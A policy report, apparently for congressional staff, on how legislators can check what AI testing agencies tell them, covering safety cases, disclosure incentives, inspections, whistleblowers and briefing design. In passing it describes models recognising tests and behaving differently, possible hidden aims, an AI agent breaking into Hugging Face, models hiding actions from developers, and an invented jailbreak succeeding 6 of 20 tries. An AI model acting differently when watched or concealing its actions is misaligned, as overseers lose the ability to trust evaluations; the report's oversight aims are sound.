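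Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat to the change log. The company warned that seeing no failures in tests does not prove a model reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. Few people who saw the 0 per cent score in the announcement will have read that log. A reporting requirement could make the company put the caveat beside the score.

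A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in ordinary use. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a model that takes a real network for a simulated one may attack it more readily. The agency should report what share of transcripts contain signs that the model recognised the test, and whether it behaved differently in those. That share is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evidence from real use, collected with proper protection for customers' privacy, is a better check.

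The agency should also say whether the developer built the test before or after training the model. If the developer trained the model on tasks very similar to the test, a high score may show only that the model learned to pass that test.

### Can a committee read a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

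AI developers have begun to write something similar. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) distinguished *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* from a safety case and concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long, and few legislators will read it. But its contents pages set out the argument on misalignment as eight claims in fairly plain English, so a staffer can check how the argument fits together without judging the technical evidence.

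Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden aims that affect its behaviour everywhere. It bases this partly on its own assessment of how the models behave, which consists largely of tests. The company lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes, which would weaken those tests. If hidden aims do exist, Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument therefore depends heavily on the hidden aims being absent, and a staffer can ask what the company would expect to have seen by now if they were present.

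Reading a safety report will not reveal bad evidence behind it. METR found that, in its February report, Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. A committee would have needed the survey itself and someone who could interpret it to discover either problem.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that checking safety cases is the right priority. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

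A well-organised argument is not proof, but legislators still need somewhere to start with the evidence. A one-page safety case can show them where the argument is weakest, and a technical adviser can then read the evidence on that point. The agency should write this page, because a developer will naturally write a safety case that defends its own model.

### Attackers and trade secrets

Companies and officials will object that describing weak points helps attackers and competitors. As with CAISI's test reports, this is a good reason to withhold a method, such as the wording that gets past a filter, but not a success rate, such as 6 in 20 tries. The agency can put the method in a classified annex and publish the rate, waiting a few weeks if the developer needs time to fix the problem.

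A dispute in Britain over trade secrets concerns evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of the company's research. METR quoted Anthropic as saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A House of Commons committee then asked for the full version. On 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the removals made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

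Removing the pages protects Anthropic's profits, but that isn't its only reason. If the pages describe ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the whole industry move faster, which is one of the committee's worries. Byrne's proposal largely addresses this, because a few members and advisers could read a copy in a secure room without it reaching any competitor. The copy could still leak, so the committee should first agree on who can read it and how to keep notes safe.

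Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra points out that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. If a company hides how its monitoring failed, others are more likely to repeat the mistake.

Withholding information can also make a public statement sound more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched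 the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two. The Iraq estimate showed that a public report must state each finding with the same confidence as the secret version, and that rule would have caught this discrepancy.

### A specimen safety entry

The entry below continues the example of Model X, which broke into 34 of 40 simulated company networks when its developer switched off refusals. The agency cannot claim that the model is unable to do this kind of harm, so its verdict depends on the safeguards. All names, dates and figures are invented.

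| Item | Specimen entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Developer A's safeguards stop most people from using Model X, version 2.1, to break into company networks. This applies only to the public service. |
| Previous verdict | In March 2027 the agency made the same claim with high confidence. |
| Reason | The model refuses most such requests, a filter blocks harmful answers that get through, and the developer suspends accounts that keep trying. |
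| Evidence | In June 2027 the agency sent 600 varied requests using known methods. None succeeded, so the success rate for such methods is probably below 0.5 per cent. Three specialists then spent two weeks looking for new methods. They found one, which worked in 6 of 20 tries. |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | In 90 of the 600 transcripts. The model refused in the other 510 as well. |
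| Known incidents | Two customers used the model in real break-ins between March and June. Developer A searched its records from 1 April onwards, but not those from March. |
| Weakest point | The specialists had two weeks, while attackers have as long as they like. Developer A reports that it has blocked the new method, but the agency has not retested it. |
| Not covered | Version 2.3, which the developer uses internally; a stolen copy of the model, whose safeguards a thief could remove; and whether the model would attack a network without being asked |
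| Confidence | Moderate that the safeguards stop casual misuse, and low that they stop a skilled and patient attacker |
| What would change the verdict | Another method that works more than one time in ten; a filter failure lasting over an hour; a third real break-in; or a new version of the model |
| Withheld from the public version | The method that worked. Including it would make the risk look about the same. |

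The reporting requirement can oblige the agency to notify the committee within seven days if any of the conditions it listed as changing the verdict occurs, so that members do not have to wait for the next quarterly briefing to learn that the verdict no longer holds. The agency should set these conditions when it gives the verdict, because it will be tempted to relax them once one has been met.

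## Checking what the agency says

An agency's safety entry can be true in every line and still leave a committee more or less worried than the evidence warrants. Officials who admit that they missed an incident could face an angry hearing and perhaps lose their jobs. An office has reason to stress the danger if it wants a larger budget, or to play it down if it is defending its record. A testing centre that depends on developers for access may go easy on them.

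White House clearance also limits what agency witnesses say. Under OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), witnesses must give "frank and complete answers" to all questions, but should not volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the president's programme or budget request. They are also expected to support the president's budget, so a testing director who is asked whether the centre has enough money will defend the president's figure. But if a member asks how many leading models the centre lacked the staff to test last quarter, the director must answer fully.

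Written answers sent after a hearing go back through OMB if they touch on legislation or the budget, so a live answer is usually the least filtered one a committee will get. Congress can exempt an agency from this review by law. OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (2017) exempts agencies required by statute to send reports or testimony to Congress without prior clearance, and the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission have had this protection for decades. One sentence of statute could do the same for an AI agency, though the agency would still have its own reasons to slant the facts.

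### What advice is worth when nobody can check it

Economists have a standard model of how much a listener can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something different. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, assumed that the adviser can say anything without penalty and that the listener cannot verify it.

Suppose the true risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agency knows the number. The committee wants its level of concern to match the risk, while the agency wants that level to be 0.1 lower. The committee knows about this bias.

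If the committee took the agency's exact figures at face value, an agency that saw a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the level of concern it wanted. The committee would learn to add 0.1, the agency would report even lower figures, and the committee would soon learn nothing from them.

A cruder statement can still be credible. Suppose the agency says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. A committee that hears "below" will set its concern at 0.35, the midpoint of that range, and one that hears "above" will set it at 0.85. If the risk is exactly 0.7, the agency wants a concern of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other. It prefers to say "below" at any lower risk and "above" at any higher risk, so it tells the truth.

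A dividing line at 0.5 would not work. The answer "below" would produce a concern of 0.25, and "above" would produce 0.75. An agency that saw a risk of 0.55 would want a concern of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it would falsely say "below".

As the bias grows, the agency can convey less. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives a general formula for the dividing lines, which gives these results:

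| How much less worried the agency wants the committee to be | Most levels of risk it can credibly distinguish | Dividing lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

The committee learns nothing in the bottom row, whatever the agency says. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare compares the extreme case to a job applicant telling an employer "I'm a good worker", which every applicant would say.

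When an agency is inclined to reassure, its reassurances are vaguer than its warnings. With a bias of 0.1, a warning that the risk is "above 0.7" places it in a range 0.3 wide, while a reassurance that it is "below 0.7" covers everything from no risk to a fairly serious one. A committee should therefore take such an agency's warnings seriously and ask for much more detail when it says the risk is low. If the agency instead exaggerates risk to win a larger budget, the dividing line moves to 0.3, and the committee should take its reassurances seriously and ask for much more detail about its warnings.

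Real briefings can be more informative than those in the model, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime and officials who come back every quarter have a reputation to protect. They can also be less informative, because a committee seldom knows how large the agency's bias is. Sobel and Crawford found that, under their assumptions, an adviser conveys more when the two sides' preferences are closer. If a committee punishes officials for every problem they admit, they will want it to worry less, and it will probably learn less from them.

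### Evidence that the committee can check

Agencies can convey much more with evidence they cannot fake, such as dated test records. Suppose a developer's safeguards are scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each score is equally likely, and the committee knows the agency has the score. The agency wants to reassure the committee. It can show the record or keep quiet, but it cannot alter the record.

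An agency with a score of 5 will show it. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so an agency with a 3 or a 4 does better to show its score too. That leaves only 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an agency with a 2 also shows its score. Only an agency with a 1 stays silent, so the committee can infer its score without seeing the record.

People often fail to reason this far. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment with a similar game. As the theory predicts, players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. But many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Legislators get very little feedback, since they may not learn what an agency left out until years later, if ever.

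The reasoning also fails if the agency might not have the evidence. A committee that cannot tell "we did not test this" from "we tested it and disliked the result" has to give a silent agency the benefit of the doubt. The committee can prevent this with a reporting requirement that lists the tests it expects and makes the agency mark each one as done and reported, done and withheld, or not done. Members should then assume a withheld result is bad news unless the agency gives a convincing reason for withholding it, such as protecting a method attackers could use.

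### Inspections and complaints

Legislators can look for problems themselves or wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as active, direct and costly, with staff reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor an agency themselves. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms because they cost it less and point it to problems voters care about.

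Complaints work only if someone outside can see the problem. Hugging Face could disclose the July break-in by OpenAI's agent because it was the victim. But if a model tampers with its developer's own systems, or the developer skips a test it promised to run, outsiders probably won't notice. Complainants also have their own interests, so a competitor might report a rival's trivial fault and keep quiet about one the whole industry shares.

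Legislators need inspections to find hidden problems, but even a small inspection can help. Suppose the agency's report leaves out one in ten of the incidents that developers recorded. If staff pick 30 incidents at random from the developers' logs and look for them in the report, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.9³⁰). The check takes a few days a quarter and requires legal access to the logs. It won't reveal incidents that the developers failed to record.

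*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) questions the beliefs that expert officials will always mislead legislators and that oversight is enough to stop them. How well oversight works depends largely on how a committee arranges its checks. If several committees oversee the same agency, for example, each may leave the inspections to the others, so the law should name one committee to do them.

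### Letters that nobody may edit

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so Congress has to rely on experts to know whether the weapons in the stockpile still work. Since 2002 the law has required annual assessments from the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons. Each must assess the weapons' safety and reliability, among other things, and say whether the country needs to resume underground testing.

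The directors and the commander send their reports to the secretaries of defence and energy, who can attach comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged by 1 February. The president can also comment and must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If that doesn't happen, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March, so a president who withholds the reports gains only two weeks. Each laboratory director must also have a team that includes outside experts challenge the assessment.

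The committees get four separate opinions and can see where they differ, whereas a single report agreed within an agency may hide disagreements. The laboratories still aren't neutral, because they earn their money from maintaining the weapons. The reports are also secret, so outsiders cannot judge how candid they are.

For AI, the equivalent author would be the official who runs the tests, who is probably less exposed to political pressure than the head of the agency. A committee could ask for separate letters from the heads of testing at CAISI and the National Security Agency, since both test what models can do in cyber attacks. The letters could accompany each quarterly report:

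> With each quarterly report, the official who directs the agency's testing shall sign a letter stating which models the agency tested, which it could not test, and whether the report fairly describes the results. A panel that includes outside experts shall review the letter, and the official shall attach the panel's objections. The Director and the Secretary may add comments but may not change the letter, and no other office may require clearance of the letter. If the committees have not received the letter within 15 days after the official signs it, the official shall brief them within the next 15 days.

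The executive branch may resist, as the Justice Department argued in 1982 that Congress cannot constitutionally require subordinate officials to report to it directly without their superiors' review. The stockpile law avoids much of this objection by sending the reports through the president, and the draft above could do the same, with a short deadline for each step. A director who cannot edit the letter could still appoint a compliant person to write it, so the law should also require the agency to tell the committees when it replaces the author and why.

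### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created a separate office in 1983 to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, because the military services that wanted the weapons were also testing them. The office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sends an annual report to the secretary of defence and to Congress at the same time. The secretary can comment on the report but cannot delay it to revise it. A major weapon generally cannot go into full production until the director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

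The office gave Congress facts that the weapons' sponsors had little reason to publicize. For example, its reports on the F-35 fighter documented hundreds of unresolved faults. The Pentagon kept buying the aircraft despite the reports, but members of Congress could no longer claim to be unaware of the faults.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He said a review had found redundant work in the office, whose job included overseeing tests of the military's AI systems. The director's legal duties did not change. With half its staff, the office can still deliver its annual report on time, but it will probably have examined fewer systems, or examined them less closely.

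If Congress sets up a similar office to check the government's AI testing, it should give the office its own line in the budget and require written notice before anyone cuts its staff by more than, say, a tenth. In each report, the office should also list the tests it did not have the staff to observe. The office would cost more than letting CAISI check its own work, and it would compete with CAISI for the few people who can do this work. Congress could start with ten people who repeat a sample of CAISI's tests.

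### Auditors and inspectors general

The executive branch can delay GAO's reports but not edit them. The agency's annual budget documents must list the public recommendations from GAO and the inspector general that have been open for at least a year, with their status. Under a 2024 law, the documents must also list reporting requirements the agency considers outdated, as the OMB circular explains. A staffer should read the two lists together, since an agency may want to stop reporting on the subject of an unwelcome audit.

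GAO could compare CAISI's briefings with the test records behind them and report what the briefings left out. If the FRONTIER Act passes, GAO could also compare the briefings with the findings of licensed verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, these verifiers would have access to developers' unredacted records at any time. But GAO's audits often take a year or more, during which several generations of AI models can be released. GAO also has no general right to inspect a private company's records. Its recommendations are not binding, and the White House did not carry out its advice on counting laboratories.

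GAO has also had trouble getting records and has faced threats to its own budget. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of the energy task force he chaired, and a judge dismissed the case. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

An inspector general has closer access to the agency's files and can subpoena documents from companies. The agency's head must send the inspector general's half-yearly reports to Congress within 30 days, and may comment on them but not change them. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency's head must send that report to Congress within seven days. The Commerce Department's inspector general could check whether CAISI told the committees about every serious test result, and whether anyone asked its staff to soften one.

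A president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. A committee that relies on a single inspector general can suddenly lose its check on the agency, so it should also ask GAO for periodic audits.

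### Insiders who report

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent. The law then required the acting Director of National Intelligence to send it to the intelligence committees within seven days, but he withheld it. On 9 September Atkinson told the House committee that a complaint existed, and members received it about two weeks later. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. The committee could press for the complaint because an official other than the acting Director was able to tell members that it existed.

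Most of the useful insiders in AI work for companies, where federal protection is patchy. Until May 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend that Congress pass stronger protections for AI whistleblowers. They argue that the information companies share voluntarily with the government will probably not be enough as they come to have more to lose from openness.

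A law could protect company employees who tell the agency, its inspector general or a committee of jurisdiction about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. It should also cancel any contract term that forbids such reports. The inspector general could tell the committees every quarter how many complaints the agency has received and how many it has not yet investigated, without naming anyone.

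Whistleblowers can be wrong, see only part of a problem or hold a grudge against their employer. A complaint may also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The committee needs a secure way to receive complaints, and someone who can judge them, before it invites any. If staff mishandle the first serious complaint, other whistleblowers may not come forward.

### A committee's own investigation

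A committee can bypass the agency and investigate companies directly. Two House committees did this in 2026, looking into American companies' use of Chinese open models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in April and covered how the models were trained, where their data came from and how companies acquired them. The committees published their findings on 20 November, with a classified annex.

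Investigators obtained documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, and received briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. An agency briefing would probably not have included the internal company records they saw.

The House Committee on Homeland Security found that Chinese models were already widely used in the American economy but that much of this use was "hard to track". A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from. After seven months of investigation, the committee could not produce a figure for how much American companies use these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committee's 12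 recommendations include a bill of materials for AI, a list of the models inside a product, which someone would have to keep before that use could be measured.

Three well-known companies cannot show how common a practice is. The committees also relied on others for technical facts. Their foreword warns that a new Chinese model can build cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the source for this is an American developer, which has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of cheap foreign rivals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, judged the model to be the most capable open model in cyber security. An agency's tests can therefore matter even to an inquiry that set out to look beyond the agency.

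An investigation also takes staff away from other work, and AI models may have changed a great deal by the time it ends. A committee's own investigation is probably most useful for answering a narrow question that the agency has avoided, such as whether a developer ran the promised tests before a particular release.

### Technical staff

Congress once had its own experts to check agencies' technical claims. The Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s, answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and could contradict the executive branch. In 1988 it studied the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence system and found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Pentagon was promoting the system and had little reason to volunteer that conclusion.

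Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its studies took too long, often more than a year, that other bodies could do the work, and that it leaned towards the Democrats. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work. Britain's Parliament has had a smaller office since 1989 that writes short briefings on scientific subjects for members of both Houses.

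A new Office of Technology Assessment would have the same problem with speed, since a year-long study of AI models would be out of date when it was published. A committee that receives quarterly briefings has more use for one or two permanent technical staff with clearances. They can read the test records in the five days before a session and notice, for example, that a score comes from an easier edition of the test. For harder questions, they could call on GAO's team or a list of outside specialists who have declared their interests.

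AI companies pay far more than Congress, and Egan and colleagues note that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of them. Many candidates for adviser jobs will have worked for a developer or hope to do so later. Some congressional offices use fellows whose salaries come from foundations, which costs Congress nothing but can bring in people whose funders have strong views on AI policy. Committees should disclose who pays each adviser and try to have two advisers who are likely to disagree.

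### Estimating what is missing

Technical staff can sometimes estimate how many incidents the agency has missed, but they need a second list from an independent source. Suppose the agency lists 40 AI incidents for a year, a group of outside researchers lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists.

The agency found 12 of the researchers' 30 incidents, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all incidents, the 40 on its list come from a total of about 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither. Biologists use this method to count wild animals, and the US Census Bureau uses it to estimate how many people a census missed.

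With an overlap of only 12, the total is uncertain even if everything else is right. It could plausibly lie between about 65 and 130. The method also assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear on the other, and for AI incidents this is often false. Famous incidents tend to be on both lists, which makes the agency look more thorough than it is. Suppose that staff separate the incidents that got press coverage from those that did not:

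| | Agency's list | Researchers' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| No press coverage | 25 | 18 | 3 | 150 |
| Both groups | 40 | 30 | 12 | 170 |

The same lists now give an estimated total of 170 incidents instead of 100, with 112 on neither list instead of 42. The second row is very rough because its overlap is only three, but it does show that 42 was probably too low.

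The estimate can also be too high. If the agency mainly records break-ins and the researchers mainly record harmful advice from chatbots, few incidents will appear on both lists even if each list is nearly complete in its own area. Staff may also fail to match incidents that the two lists describe differently. If they recognise only 8 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. Staff should first check that the lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.

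If a model hides what it did from its developer and no outsider is affected, the incident cannot reach either list, and the formula leaves it out. The result is therefore best read as an estimate of the incidents that someone could have found. The committee can ask the agency to explain a large gap and to say which kinds of incident the other list caught more often.

For AI, staff could compare the incidents that developers report to the government with those that victims, researchers and journalists find. State reports would be another source, but California's will be anonymised, so staff could not tell whether a federal list already includes the same incident. Legislators could solve this by requiring a shared reference number for each incident, so that staff could match entries without learning which company was involved.

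## Holding the briefing and following it up

A committee can check an accurate report against a second list and still act on a misreading of it. Members may hear a technical briefing between two votes, and they already have opinions about the companies and countries involved. Several experiments with serving politicians show how they respond to new information.

### What politicians do with new information

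Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested short staff briefings in an American state legislature. A staffer from the Veterans Caucus met 76 legislators one at a time, briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16 veterans' bills, and gave them a printed summary of those four. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others, a difference of about one extra cosponsor for every 19 bill briefings.

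The staffer pointed out a serious drafting error in one of the 16 bills. About 93 per cent of the legislators who had not heard about the error voted for the bill, against 76 per cent of those who had. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have been acting on an outdated warning. This is a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, but it is a good reason for an agency to tell members when an earlier warning no longer applies.

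The briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely backed the sponsor's other bills, but they seemed to influence some legislators who missed them and worked closely with a colleague who attended. Secrecy rules would prevent most of this indirect influence after a closed briefing. Zelizer also doubts that a one-page report would sway US senators on a prominent issue. Unlike an agency, the staffer had no record to defend. The experiment measured support for bills, not understanding of a risk.

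In an experiment reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited a random group of Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The mayors also got a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 per cent. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the gain across everyone invited was only about 4 points.

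In a separate experiment, researchers asked 764 Brazilian officials how well preschool programmes work, then showed some of them, chosen partly by chance, the result of a study. On average, those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The researchers found little sign that officials resisted results they disliked.

Danish city councillors resisted unwelcome figures more. In a 2014 survey, 954 of them compared invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, or on residents' satisfaction with two road contractors. One supplier was clearly better, but they had to work out the percentages to see it. When the suppliers had neutral names such as A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84 to 98 per cent of those whose politics fitted the figures chose correctly,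 against 38 to 61 per cent of those whose politics clashed most with them. Giving councillors five sets of figures instead of one did not narrow the gap, and may have widened it.

The choice of subject probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Outsourcing divides Danish parties, while preschool programmes may not divide Brazilian mayors in the same way. AI briefings cover both divisive and less divisive subjects. Few members have a political stake in a model's score on an intrusion test, but many have one in whether a Chinese model beats an American one. Briefers could first show the results labelled "Model A" and "Model B", take questions, and then name the developers.

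Asking members to explain their reading of the evidence may not help. Christensen and Moynihan found that having to justify an evaluation made the Danish public rely less on their attitudes, but politicians resisted the effect. Before the briefing, members could instead write down what result would change their minds.

Politicians also struggle to tell strong evidence from weak. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies, most of whom treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. AI briefings contain many large effects, so the briefer should give the number of trials before the result. Training can help a little. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026)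 reports a trial in which 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain took a two-hour course on either evidence or another subject. The course on evidence improved participants' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence.

Stories attract legislators' attention at least as well as facts. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in late 2021 that sent emails about AI to about 7,300 US state legislators. Those who received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, clicked on links or signed up for a webinar 30 per cent more often than those who received only basic information about the sender. Expert facts worked about equally well. Clicks show interest but not understanding, so a briefer who opens with an incident should immediately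 explain how often such incidents happen.

*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* found that after a large trial showed a programme did not work, policymakers lowered their opinion of it and also wanted fewer trials. A committee can guard against a similar reaction to AI tests by writing the testing schedule into law before the first bad result.

None of these experiments tested a committee briefing, and none took place behind closed doors. The most recent work, the People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), instead describes an experiment on which kinds of evidence policymakers prefer when they judge social programmes. The nearest work in Congress is a randomised trial that matched researchers with congressional offices. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the trial changed how offices used research in legislation, but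 it tested a continuing relationship rather than a quarterly session. A committee could test its own briefings at little cost by asking members and staff five factual questions one week after each session to see which points they remember.

### What listeners hear in "likely"

Officials who brief on risk often use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. American intelligence agencies have a standard scale for these words, which Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reproduce:

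| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% |

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When the statements used probability words alone, readers' ranges overlapped the official ranges for those words by 32 per cent on average. When the statements also gave the official range in brackets beside the word, the overlap rose to 66 per cent. A link to the official scale, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word, helped much less.

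Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure penalised readers who gave a narrower range inside the official one. On their fairer measure, the overlap was 51 per cent for words alone and 82 per cent with numbers in brackets, so brackets still helped. More than half the participants were Australian and none was taking part as a legislator, but the statements were like those members of Congress receive. Members in a closed session mostly listen, so officials should say the number aloud each time.

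Agencies also define probability words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent for NATO and 66 to 100 per cent for the UN's climate panel. A 58 per cent chance is "likely" to an American intelligence officer but not to a NATO one, which matters to a committee that compares American and NATO assessments.

The American scale has no term for a chance below 1 per cent, so an official who uses only the scale cannot express the enormous difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that readers tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

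The same risk can also sound better or worse depending on how officials state it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving the chance of harm, because "90 per cent safe" may encourage people to take more risk than "10 per cent unsafe". A briefer could give both figures to avoid steering members either way.

Staff who summarise briefings with a language model have another reason to insist on numerical probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research showing that models interpret probability words differently depending on their own beliefs about the statement, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people.

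### The Senate's AI briefings of 2023

In summer 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged three briefings on AI for all senators. The second, on 11 July, was classified. About 70 senators came, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. The briefers included the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, and the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. The briefing covered AI's implications for national security and how the American military could use it in attack and defence, according to *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. Schumer said afterwards that comprehensive legislation would take months, not years.

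That autumn Schumer held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a policy roadmap that urged committees to write bills and proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

The briefings are hardly to blame for that, since senators disagreed about what a law should do. Attendance was a success, with 70 senators coming to a session that no law required. But the three briefings covered different subjects, so the same officials never returned to tell senators which of their judgments had held up. Anyone relying today on what officials said in July 2023 has an account of models that are now several generations old.

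Senior officials can make commitments for their departments, but they may know the details less well than the specialists below them, so a committee should ask for one of each.

### An hour in the room

A committee that already has the written report need not spend the session listening to someone read it out. An hour could run like this:

| Minutes | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Lead briefer | Last quarter's forecasts, each beside what happened |
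| 10–25 | Head of testing | What has changed since the last briefing, starting with the most serious change |
| 25–35 | An official who disagrees with a main finding | The disagreement, and what evidence would settle it |
| 35–55 | Members and staff | Questions |
| 55–60 | Committee clerk | Each question still open, with a name and a due date |

Starting with the old forecasts helps members judge how much to trust the new ones. This takes ten minutes that the agency would probably prefer to spend on its latest results, so the requirement should specify the order. The account of changes should include new dangers, warnings that no longer apply, and subjects the agency has dropped.

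A junior official may hesitate to contradict a superior in front of members, so the chair can ask the lead briefer to present the opposing case first, then ask the official who holds that view whether the account was fair. If everyone agrees, the chair can ask which agency, developer or outside researcher would object, and why. Members are less likely to miss a doubt when they hear it from the person who has it. In 2002, the specialists' doubts about Iraq's weapons were available to members, but few opened the pages that contained them.

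The clerk should also record why each question is still open, because the reasons call for different remedies. The entries below are invented.

| Open question | Why it is open | Who must answer | Due |
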